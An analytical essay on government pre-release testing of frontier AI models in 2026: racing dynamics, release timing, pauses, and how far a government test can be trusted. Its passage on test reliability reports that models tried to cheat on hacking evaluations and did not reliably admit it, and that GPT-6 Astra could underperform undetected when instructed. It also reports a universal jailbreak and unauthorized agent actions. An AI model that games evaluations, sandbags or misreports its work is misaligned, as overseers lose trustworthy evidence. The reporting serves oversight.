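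Sacks also accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licenses. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Dan Shipper, who runs the AI subscription company Every, told Axios that government involvement was important but had to balance safety against broad access.

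Other critics objected mainly to how officials made decisions. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the arrangement an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it "a backdoor licensing regime". The White House answered that companies alone decided when to release their models, but that answer is hard to apply to Anthropic, which had received an order. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

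Unclear rules hurt coordination as well as fairness. If Ash can't predict whether officials will restrict Birch's model, it can't count on the government to stop Birch from releasing while Ash holds back. Companies may also become less willing to report what their models can do. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, had little sympathy for Anthropic after the export controls. Kahn reports that he thought a company that kept presenting its product as a weapon should expect a government to believe it. A developer that agrees has reason to say less about its next model, and its rivals would then learn less about when a danger had arrived.

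Some safety advocates thought the companies' own pauses did too little. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute said that keeping people in control would take more than a temporary pause by one company. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, welcomed the pauses as a first step but wanted slowdowns that were predictable, verifiable and common to all the leading developers. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more positive about OpenAI's decision. She argued that developers should take as long as they need to meet a reasonable safety standard, whatever that turns out to be. Developers could meet the standard at different speeds, but they would still need to agree on it, and each would need a way to check that the others had met it.

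## Can shared testing line up releases and speed up the race?

Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1, 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public eight days later. Without the government's involvement, the two launches might have been further apart, since Anthropic had first released Fable 5 on June 9 and OpenAI began its restricted preview 17 days later.

Releases can line up because a fast company waits or because a slow one hurries. Only the second speeds up the race.

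### Three ways a review could move a rival's date

A common review period could line up developers' release schedules. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the law firm Skadden advised developers to consider allowing for the June executive order's review of up to 30 days in their release plans. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* points out that the 30 days come before the trusted partners get the model, so the delay to the public release can be longer.

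If every review takes the same time, releases stay as far apart as the submissions were. If Ash submits a model on March 1 and Birch on March 20, and each review takes 30 days, they can release on March 31 and April 19, still 19 days apart. The dates converge if officials review models in batches or make everyone wait for the same decision. If officials clear both models on April 19, Ash releases 19 days later than it otherwise could and Birch releases no earlier, so the shared date slows the race. Something like this happened on June 26. O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that OpenAI announced the limits on GPT-5.6 that day, and that Anthropic announced hours later that the government had approved a limited release of Mythos 5.

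A review can also reveal that a competitor's launch is near. Suppose Birch plans to finish its safeguards on March 31, submit its model that day and release it on April 30, after a 30-day review. On March 5 it hears that Ash submitted a model four days earlier. Birch now expects Ash to launch around the end of the month, so it skips the last three weeks of safeguard work, submits on March 10 and releases on April 9. News of Ash's review has made Birch's release earlier and less safe. Birch's own review limits the damage, because Birch can't launch until the 30 days are up.

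Birch first has to find out about Ash's review. The order promises developers confidentiality, as Pillsbury notes, but news of a review can still get out. OpenAI had said in early June that it would let the government review its models (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*). A rival that later heard about a review of GPT-5.6 would have known that a release usually came next.

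*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives some reason to expect Birch to hurry. Participants played in pairs without knowing how long the race would last. In each round, safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and brought a larger immediate reward but exposed them to a private risk. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe option if their opponent had just done so. Being behind kept players choosing it, and being ahead tended to make them choose it less. News of a review could therefore make Birch less careful, and could make Ash more careful if Ash learned that it was ahead. The experiment is only suggestive, because companies have lawyers, boards and safety teams that the players did not.

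Finally, when officials clear one developer's model, the others learn something about what officials will accept. Suppose Birch is considering spending six weeks on an extra filter because it thinks there is a 50% chance that officials will object to its model without one. Officials then clear a similar model from Ash without the filter. Birch now puts the chance of an objection at 10%, drops the filter and launches six weeks earlier. If officials had objected to Ash's model, Birch would probably have built the filter and launched on its original date.

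Developers learn the most from a rival's clearance when the rules are unclear. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that developers still faced open questions about how the review worked, which models it covered and whether it was really voluntary. The White House had still not published the finished framework in September, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) said that the large companies had read it but open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Open-source developers would therefore have the most to learn from a rival's clearance. If the rules were published, developers would learn less from each clearance. OpenAI had asked for something close to published rules when it called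 for a "repeatable process for future model releases" in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026).

### A race between two teams

In the second mechanism, Birch cut corners because it learned about Ash. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model, described below for two teams, to study when such knowledge is dangerous.

1. Each team has a capability *x*, drawn at random from the range 0 to µ.
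2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *x* − *s*. The team with the higher score builds the first powerful AI.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The loser's precautions make no difference.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if the other team succeeds. Here *e* stands for enmity, and if it is 1, a team thinks its rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters. Skill matters more when capabilities vary widely, because a team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions.

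Suppose that µ is 2, *e* is 1, Ash's capability is 1.5 and Birch's is 1.2.

If neither team knows either team's capability, each has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where that team wins. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(2*e*), which is 1 here, so both teams take every precaution and there is no disaster.

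If each developer knows only its own capability, the formula becomes *s* = *x*/(*e* + 1). Ash chooses 0.75 and Birch chooses 0.6. Ash wins by 0.75 to 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 25%.

If Ash and Birch each know both capabilities, Birch has nothing to lose by dropping all its precautions, which gives it a score of 1.2. Ash then has to cut its own safety to 0.3 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster rises to 70%.

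The result is different if Birch is far behind, with a capability of 0.3. Birch could not catch Ash even by dropping every precaution. If Ash knew Birch's capability, it could choose complete safety and still win by 0.5 to 0.3. If Ash did not know, it would choose 0.75 again and run an unnecessary 25% risk.

Averaging over all the capabilities that the teams might have gives these chances of disaster:

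| Enmity (*e*) | Range of capability (µ) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Real developers know a lot about their own models, so the last two columns matter most. Learning about the rival raises the danger in the first and third rows, makes no difference in the second and lowers it in the fourth. Armstrong and his colleagues explain that the danger comes from races between two weak teams when each knows only its own capabilities, and from close races when each also knows the other's. When capabilities vary widely, close races are more common than races between two weak teams.

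### Adding luck to the race

In that model, the side with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) lets the weaker side win sometimes. A side whose score is ahead by *d* has a 1/(1 + e^(−*md*)) chance of winning, where e is about 2.718 and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.3 gives a 65% chance of winning when *m* is 2 and a 95% chance when *m* is 10.

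In the main example, disclosure makes the race riskier when *m* is above about 6 and safer when it is below that. A lower *m* makes the race less decisive, so two close rivals gain little by cutting corners. Disclosure also lets a weak side that would otherwise have gambled see that it is far behind and compete less.

The model was designed for states, and Emery-Xu and his coauthors illustrate it with the Cold War. The Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the United States that the Soviets were close rivals in space. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite program a low priority, but he sped it up after Sputnik, and the first American satellite followed four months later. Secrecy led to a race in missiles. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, exaggerated his country's arsenal, and the US Air Force believed it was far behind. By 1961, when the Americans discovered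 their mistake, they had built 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. The Soviet Union might have prevented some of that buildup by credibly revealing how few missiles it had.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also examine races in which the loser's precautions matter as well as the winner's. These races are more dangerous, because each side gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. They are also closer to the situation of AI companies, since the second company to release a model that can hack can cause a disaster too.

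### Which assumptions fit shared testing?

Disclosure is most harmful when rivals are close, a small lead decides the race, and nobody can stop them from cutting corners. The leading American developers are close rivals. UK AISI's results for Anthropic and OpenAI in spring 2026 were similar and came within weeks of each other.

The second condition is more doubtful. Developers keep overtaking one another, and customers can switch to a new model if they prefer it, so a lead of a few weeks in ordinary products is unlikely to matter much. A lead that short could matter a great deal if the first company to automate AI research then kept widening it. Developers who expect that have more reason to react badly to news of a close rival, even if they are wrong.

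In both models, teams learn each other's capabilities before they choose their precautions. The government institutes, however, have mostly published scores after a release, when a rival can use them only for its next AI system. News of a review before release fits the models' timing better than a published score, although it reveals less.

A tester could also change the third condition by setting a minimum level of safety. In the worked race, Birch dropped its precautions to 0 and Ash then lowered its own to 0.3. If a tester could block any AI with a safety level below 0.6, Birch's best score would be 0.6. Ash could then choose a safety level of 0.9 and still keep up. The chance of disaster would fall from 70% to 10%, even though both teams knew everything about each other's capabilities. UK AISI and CAISI have no publicly described power to do this.

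Neither model lets the teams make agreements. Emery-Xu and his coauthors note that information can play a different role when agreements are possible, because each side can make its behavior depend on the other's. So the models show what could happen if developers learned from a test how close they were but had no agreement. They don't rule out that a shared test could help developers hold back together.

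### Did releases move closer together after June 2026?

The table lists major releases by the three developers. Two unofficial lists, *AI Model Release Timeline* and *AI Model Tracker*, supply several of the earlier dates. Analytics Vidhya's *July 2026 AI Releases* and KNTS's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.1 with stronger coding and lower cache costs* supply two of the later ones. The order of the latest releases is based partly on Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which compares that model with GPT-6 Astra and a version of Gemini 4.

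| Release date | Developer and model | Known government testing or review |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet | No known dates |
| February 27, 2025 | OpenAI: GPT-4.5 | No known dates |
| March 2025 | Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro (experimental) | No known dates |
| August 7, 2025 | OpenAI: GPT-5 | UK AISI worked on safeguards from May |
| November 2025 | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.5 | No known dates |
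| December 11, 2025 | OpenAI: GPT-5.2 | No known dates |
| February 5, 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex | No known dates |
| February 5, 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6 | No known dates |
| February 17, 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No known dates |
| February 19, 2026 | Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro | No known dates |
| March 5, 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-5.4 | No known dates |
| April 7, 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview (restricted) | UK AISI published results in April |
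| April 23, 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | UK AISI published results by early May |
| *June 2, 2026* | *Executive order* | |
| June 9, 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5 | Tests before launch; export controls June 12–30 |
| June 26, 2026 (public July 9) | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 | US government access for about a month before the preview, then more testing |
| June 30, 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Sonnet 5 | No known dates |
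| September 1, 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 | UK AISI had no early access to the related Mythos 5.1 |
| By late September 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI tested it before release |
| By November 2026 | Google: Gemini 4 | No known dates |
| By November 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2 | No known dates |

One way to measure clustering is to count the days between each OpenAI release and the nearest one by Anthropic or Google. The three OpenAI releases in 2026 before the order had gaps of 0, 14 and 16 days. GPT-5.6 is the only later OpenAI release in the table with an exact date. Its preview began four days before Claude Sonnet 5 came out, and its public release came eight days after Fable 5 returned.

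These gaps are shorter than two of the three earlier ones, but the shortest gap came four months before the order, when OpenAI and Anthropic launched models on the same day. The table also leaves out some releases. One is Claude Opus 4.7, which was already out when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, so including it could shorten that 16-day gap.

One case after the order can't show a trend. If Anthropic and Google together made 12 major releases a year on random days, at least one would fall within eight days of any given OpenAI release about 44% of the time. A better test would need many more releases, along with the dates companies submitted their models and the dates they had planned to launch. Without the planned dates, nobody can tell whether a company hurried or waited.

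*Five Frontier Models Shipped in Two Weeks*, by codingwithroby, lists five models that launched or returned between July 1 and 16. The US government had delayed two of them, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but is not known to have delayed the other three: Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) on July 8, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 on July 9 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on July 16. SpaceXAI and Meta may have timed their releases around OpenAI's announced launch, but there is no public evidence that they did.

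Google's releases don't fit a shared schedule either. Gemini 3.5 Pro missed its planned June launch, and in late July Google was still testing it with partners and promising to release it "as soon as it's ready", according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026).

Ordinary competition could explain much of the clustering. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 seven weeks after GPT-5.4, and *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates* (Goldman, 2026) describes the quick turnaround as a sign of how fiercely the labs were competing. A company may also bring a launch forward to take attention away from a rival's. Training cycles could contribute too, because companies that start large training runs on the same generation of chips may finish at about the same time. Each of these explanations would produce clusters without any government testing.

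### What a pause would cost the leaders

Developers outside the tests may keep going while the leaders wait. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimated that closed models lead open-weight ones by four to seven months. It matched open-weight models with older closed models that had similar hacking scores, then compared release dates. On 70 short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On the simulated network attack TLO, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

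If the leaders stopped improving their models and the followers carried on at the same pace, the lead would shrink by a month for each month of the pause.

| Pause | If the lead starts at 4 months | If the lead starts at 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
| Six months | 2 months behind | 1 month ahead |
| Six months, with followers at half speed | 1 month ahead | 4 months ahead |

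A six-month pause could use up the whole lead. The last row allows for followers who learn from the leaders through *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The Decoder raised distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weaker hacking results. Followers who depend on it would slow down if the leaders stopped releasing better models to copy. Half speed is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much followers would slow.

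These figures apply to a pause in development. If the leaders only delayed their releases and kept training, they could lose customers without losing their technical lead. The estimate also covers only hacking, and UK AISI warned that it doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. UK AISI thought its tests probably understated what the open-weight models could do, which would make the real lead slightly shorter.

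The lead matters for security as well as profit. Defenders who can use the best closed models have those months to repair their software before anyone can download an equally capable model without safeguards. A pause would shorten that time if it also kept new models from defenders, but could preserve it if defenders got early access, as Anthropic gave them with Mythos Preview.

Even a pause that every developer joined would leave people exposed for longer to the models already in use. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the danger of having a model in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which builds up with each gain in capability. Going more slowly gives researchers time to learn how to reduce both dangers, but it also gives the danger from models in use more months to build up at each level of capability. If that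 danger were 1% a month, doubling the time at one level from two months to four would reduce the total only if safety research cut the monthly danger by more than half.

### When a common date removes the reward for rushing

Lining up releases could also slow the race. Suppose officials clear Ash's and Birch's models on the same day, April 30, whichever company finishes first. Birch gains no head start by finishing on March 10 rather than March 31, so it may as well spend those three weeks on its safeguards. In the assurance game, a company got 3 by releasing alone and 2 if both released. If a common date took away the extra 1, a company would need to be only one-half sure, rather than two-thirds sure, that its rival would hold back for holding back to be worthwhile.

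The 30-day review in the executive order doesn't line up releases, because a company that submits its model a day earlier can still release it a day earlier. Officials would need to set fixed release dates, which would give companies a different reason to rush. With four dates a year, a company that missed one by two days would have to wait three months for the next, so it might skip a safety test to be on time. Monthly dates would reduce that pressure, but a company that was a month ahead would keep its lead. Companies could also spend the extra time making their models more capable instead of safer, unless the tester checked the safeguards too. Developers outside the scheme could still release at any time.

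Rivals can also reduce the reward for rushing by agreeing to share the winner's gains. *The IAEA Solution* analyzes a pact in which the trailing developer agrees not to pursue one kind of technology in exchange for other technical discoveries from the leader. Such a pact could appeal to a company that is far behind, but it would probably appeal less to Anthropic and OpenAI, which are close enough that each could expect to lead after its next release.

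## Does a government test make a release look safer than it is?

A developer that releases a model after a government test can truthfully say that the government tested it. Some customers will take this to mean that the test found no dangerous capability, or even that the government judged the release safe, though both may be false.

Suppose one new model in five is too dangerous to release as planned. A government test misses 4% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. The developer then decides what to do.

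| What happened | Chance that a released model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| The government tested the model, and the developer would have released it whatever the result | 20% |
| The government tested the model, and the developer holds back after three alarms in four | 7% |
| The government tested the model and announced that it had found no danger | 1% |

In the middle row, 200 of 1,000 models are dangerous. The test misses 8 of them, and developers release 48 of the 192 it catches, which makes 56 dangerous releases. Of the 800 safe models, 720 pass and developers release 20 of the 80 that set off a false alarm, which makes 740 safe releases. So 56 of the 796 released models, or 7%, are dangerous. Anyone who assumes a tested model passed would put the risk at 1%, when it could be 7% or 20%.

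### What OpenAI wrote about the tests

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes the results of government testing, unlike its card for o1, and those results suggest that the model may have dangerous capabilities. UK AISI judged that GPT-5.5 might be able to carry out a complete attack by itself on a small, poorly defended network that it had already entered. CAISI found that GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on hacking challenges, but its experts saw only a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex when they tried the model themselves.

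OpenAI therefore could not argue that GPT-5.5 was unable to do harm. It placed the model at the High level for hacking, one below Critical, and relied on safeguards. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group found those safeguards sufficient, but the card does not report that either institute did.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a slightly firmer version of UK AISI's finding for GPT-5.6 Sol, and again says that OpenAI determined the safeguards were sufficient for general release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published in September, again says the company believed its safeguards were sufficient. UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, but neither that post nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published two days later at the model's launch, mentions a government tester.

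None of these documents claims that a government approved the release. The British government had ruled out such approval from the start. Its 2023 paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* said the institute's evaluations would not aim to designate any system as safe, because the available techniques might not justify doing so.

Journalists were less careful when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 after weeks of government restrictions. Holmberg (2026) reported in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* that the White House had "cleared" the launch. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* said that the Commerce Department had signed off on it. A White House official disagreed, telling Axios that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies."

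Even if officials did clear OpenAI to release GPT-5.6, they may have meant only that they no longer saw a reason to ask for a delay. That is a weaker judgment than finding the model safe, and readers can't tell from a headline about clearance which one officials made. Nobody appears to have measured how many customers trusted GPT-5.6 more because of the headlines.

### One test for everyone

Relying on one tester also changes what happens when a test is wrong. Suppose three developers' models have the same dangerous capability. Each developer uses a separate test that misses it 10% of the time, and the tests' errors are independent. All three tests miss it 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of the time, but at least one misses it 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1% of the time.

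Now suppose the three developers rely on one better test from a shared tester, which misses the danger only 4% of the time. When it does, all three are wrong together. The table shows what would happen on 1,000 such occasions.

| | Three separate tests | One shared test |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody misses the danger | 729 | 960 |
| One developer misses it | 243 | 0 |
| Two developers miss it | 27 | 0 |
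| All three miss it | 1 | 40 |
| Dangerous models missed in total | 300 | 120 |

The shared test misses fewer dangerous models, but it makes a joint mistake by the whole industry 40 times as likely. It is better if every missed model does about the same damage, or if one dangerous release is enough to cause a disaster. Separate tests could be better if a joint mistake is especially harmful, for instance because no developer is left to warn the others. With these figures, a joint mistake would have to do more than 7.6 times the damage of a single one.

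Developers could get more from separate tests by sharing warnings. If they all held back whenever any of the three tests found a danger, they would miss a danger only once in 1,000 times. They would also hold back safe models more often. If each test raised a false alarm about 5% of safe models, at least one of the three would do so 14.3% of the time.

In practice, separate tests are unlikely to be fully independent, because companies may use the same public benchmarks or make the same assumptions about attackers. Suppose a common flaw hides the danger from every test 3% of the time, and each test misses it 10% of the time overall. All three tests then miss it about 3% of the time, nearly as often as the shared test does. Three tests therefore protect against a joint mistake only if the testers work in different ways.

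The safest arrangement would be for developers to keep running their own independent tests alongside the shared one. All the tests would then miss the danger together only 0.004% of the time. A company that cut its own testing to save money, because the government was already doing some, would lose much of that protection.

### Leaning too heavily on a public score

Developers may also lean on a shared test because they know their rivals have seen it. *Social Value of Public Information* (Morris and Shin, 2002) analyzes this problem. In its model, many people estimate an unknown quantity, each using a private clue and a public clue that everyone sees. They want their estimates to be accurate but also close to everyone else's.

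The public clue helps people estimate the truth and also match other people's estimates, so they give it more weight than they would if they cared only about accuracy. Let α be the precision of the public clue and β the precision of each private clue, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. Let *r*, between 0 and 1, be how much people care about matching one another. People give the public clue a weight of α/(α + β(1 − *r*)), whereas the most accurate estimate would give it a weight of α/(α + β).

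Suppose that the true danger of a new kind of model is 50 on a scale of 100. The developers' own tests average 50, but a government test gives 30. If the two kinds of test are equally precise, the developers should weight them equally, and their estimates would average 40. If *r* is 0.75, their wish to agree leads them to give the government test a weight of 80%, and their estimates average 34, which is further from the true value of 50.

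But a noisy public clue can still be better than none. The average squared error in the model is (α + β(1 − *r*)²)/(α + β(1 − *r*))². The table uses a private precision (β) of 1 and an *r* of 0.75.

| Precision of the public clue | Best weight for accuracy | Weight that people give it | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No public clue | – | – | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 29% | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 67% | 1.00 |
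| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.68 |

A public clue does harm when it is a tenth as precise as the private ones. It makes no difference overall at half their precision, and it helps above that.

The economist Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that the harmful cases were unlikely. Making the public clue slightly more precise increases the error only if people care more about matching than about accuracy and the public clue is less than one-eighth as precise as the private ones. A public clue that is at least as precise as the private ones is always better than none. Svensson therefore thought the model was an argument for publishing information. Like Morris and Shin, he was mainly concerned with central banks, and he thought their forecasts were unlikely to be so much less precise than everyone else's.

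Svensson's argument probably applies to government tests of AI too. A developer knows its own model well, but the institutes have tested models from several companies, and CAISI can draw on classified expertise. Their tests are likely at least an eighth as precise as a developer's own.

However, the model assumes that everybody knows how precise each clue is. A developer that overestimates the government test's precision will rely on it more than the formula implies. Ordinary customers are more exposed to this error, since they have no private test to weigh against the public one.

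### How reliable are the tests?

Errors in the tests can make a model look more or less capable than it is. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, describes how cheating can make a model look more capable. Every model the institute checked for cheating sometimes tried to pass a hacking test by breaking the test's rules, for example by searching the internet for the answer or attacking the software that ran the test. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. These rates are lower bounds because the automated monitor could miss some cheating.

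When asked whether they had cheated, models did not reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. UK AISI therefore has people check the records of its published tests by hand, and it said that to the best of its knowledge no cheating had gone uncaught in those results. The institute worried that faster releases could leave outside testers too little time for these checks. METR, an outside evaluator, estimated how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but did not consider the estimate robust because it caught the model cheating so often.

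Tests can also stop too soon to show what a model can do. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the most advanced models succeeded 80% of the time on hacking tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, they succeeded at the same rate on tasks that take about 14 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra computing than older ones, so an institute that kept the same limit from year to year would underestimate each generation by more. If it applied that limit to every company's model, it would underestimate them all at once, which is the joint mistake in the table of 1,000 occasions.

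Small samples add to the uncertainty. GPT-5.5's success rate on TLO, UK AISI's simulated network attack, is one in ten in OpenAI's April card, three in ten in the institute's own results and two in ten in OpenAI's July card. The institute may have tested different versions or used different settings, but chance could also explain the differences. A model with a true success rate of 20% would succeed one to three times in ten attempts about 77% of the time.

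A model could also hide an ability on purpose. OpenAI reported that when instructed to underperform in tests, GPT-6 Astra could do so without monitors detecting it. OpenAI did not report that Astra does this unprompted. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning about its tests of the model's behavior to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026): "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

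OpenAI could truthfully say that UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards before release, but that statement would leave out the more important fact that the institute had not confirmed the final safeguards worked. UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that got past the hacking safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then made several changes, but the version it gave the institute to recheck had a configuration problem, so UK AISI could not verify the final safeguards. OpenAI reported that the final safeguards blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from a separate set of outside tests.

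Testing can also be dangerous itself. UK AISI's *Incident Report* acknowledges that when the institute's agents took unauthorized actions in July 2026, it had no monitoring designed to catch them.

### Who does CAISI answer to?

A tester also needs to be free to report bad news, and CAISI's independence came into doubt in 2026. The government removed the center's new head in April. Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed an October report by The Information. They were Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The administration was also planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and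 Cairncross.

On November 8, the Associated Press reported that the White House had recently asked for more direct contact with CAISI's work, with the center's officials reporting informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), said that CAISI had no permanent leader by then and had stopped publishing its research.

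Kratsios's and Cairncross's offices had asked for the limits on GPT-5.6 that CAISI's tests later helped to end. A center that reports to the officials who requested a restriction may find it harder to say that the restriction was unnecessary, or that they lifted it too early.

Political pressure could push a test result in either direction. An administration that wants American companies to stay ahead of China might prefer a finding that a model is harmless, while one in a dispute with a company might prefer a finding that that company's model is dangerous. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a CAISI result for either reason, but if CAISI doesn't publish its results, outsiders are unlikely to notice such a change.

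Closer ties to the White House could also help, because officials who hear about a dangerous capability directly can act on it sooner, and a tester that officials ignore would do little good. CAISI could keep those advantages and still reassure outsiders if it had a permanent head with a fixed term and a rule requiring it to publish at least a summary of each test by a set date.

UK AISI is also part of a government, and it depends on developers for early access. A company that disliked a critical report could decline to submit its next model. UK AISI has nonetheless continued to publish unflattering findings, including its September report on GPT-6 Astra's unauthorized attacks in simulations. When both institutes test the same model, each provides some check on the other, but they have worked together on methods and could miss the same problems.

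Credit-rating agencies show the risk when many people rely on a few outside judges. Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors bought mortgage securities partly because agencies had rated them triple-A, the top grade. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. The agencies had made similar mistakes about many securities at once, and a shared tester could do the same with many AI models.

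The comparison with rating agencies fails in important ways. Companies that issued securities paid the agencies to rate them and could hire a different agency, but developers don't pay the institutes for a favorable result. The agencies also gave each security a simple grade, and financial rules required some investors to rely on those grades. UK AISI and CAISI don't grade safety, and no rule limits customers to models that one of them has approved. Developers influence the institutes mainly through access, and several of the bills in Congress would reduce that influence by giving the government power to stop models.

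### Is an imperfect check better than a developer's word?

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, though some safeguards were stronger than others. Of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of malicious request. A buyer with only the two developers' assurances would have had no reliable way to tell which model was harder to jailbreak.

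Developers also have a motive to overlook faults in a product they want to sell, so even a mediocre outside test can help. Suppose a developer's own tests miss 10% of dangers and an independent government test misses half. Together they miss 5%. But if the developer tests less carefully because the government is also checking, and its miss rate doubles to 20%, the two tests together miss 10%, the same as the developer originally missed alone.

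A government test also makes the public safer if people treat it as one more piece of evidence. But people who think the government has approved the model may take more risks, which can make them less safe. For example, a hospital might connect the model to its patient records without doing its own security review.

Developers could reduce that danger with little effort by stating which version the institute tested, what it found, whether it rechecked any repairs, and who decided that the model was safe enough to release. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card contains nearly all of this. An announcement that said only "tested by the UK AI Security Institute" would also have been true, but customers would not have learned about the six-hour jailbreak or the unverified repair.
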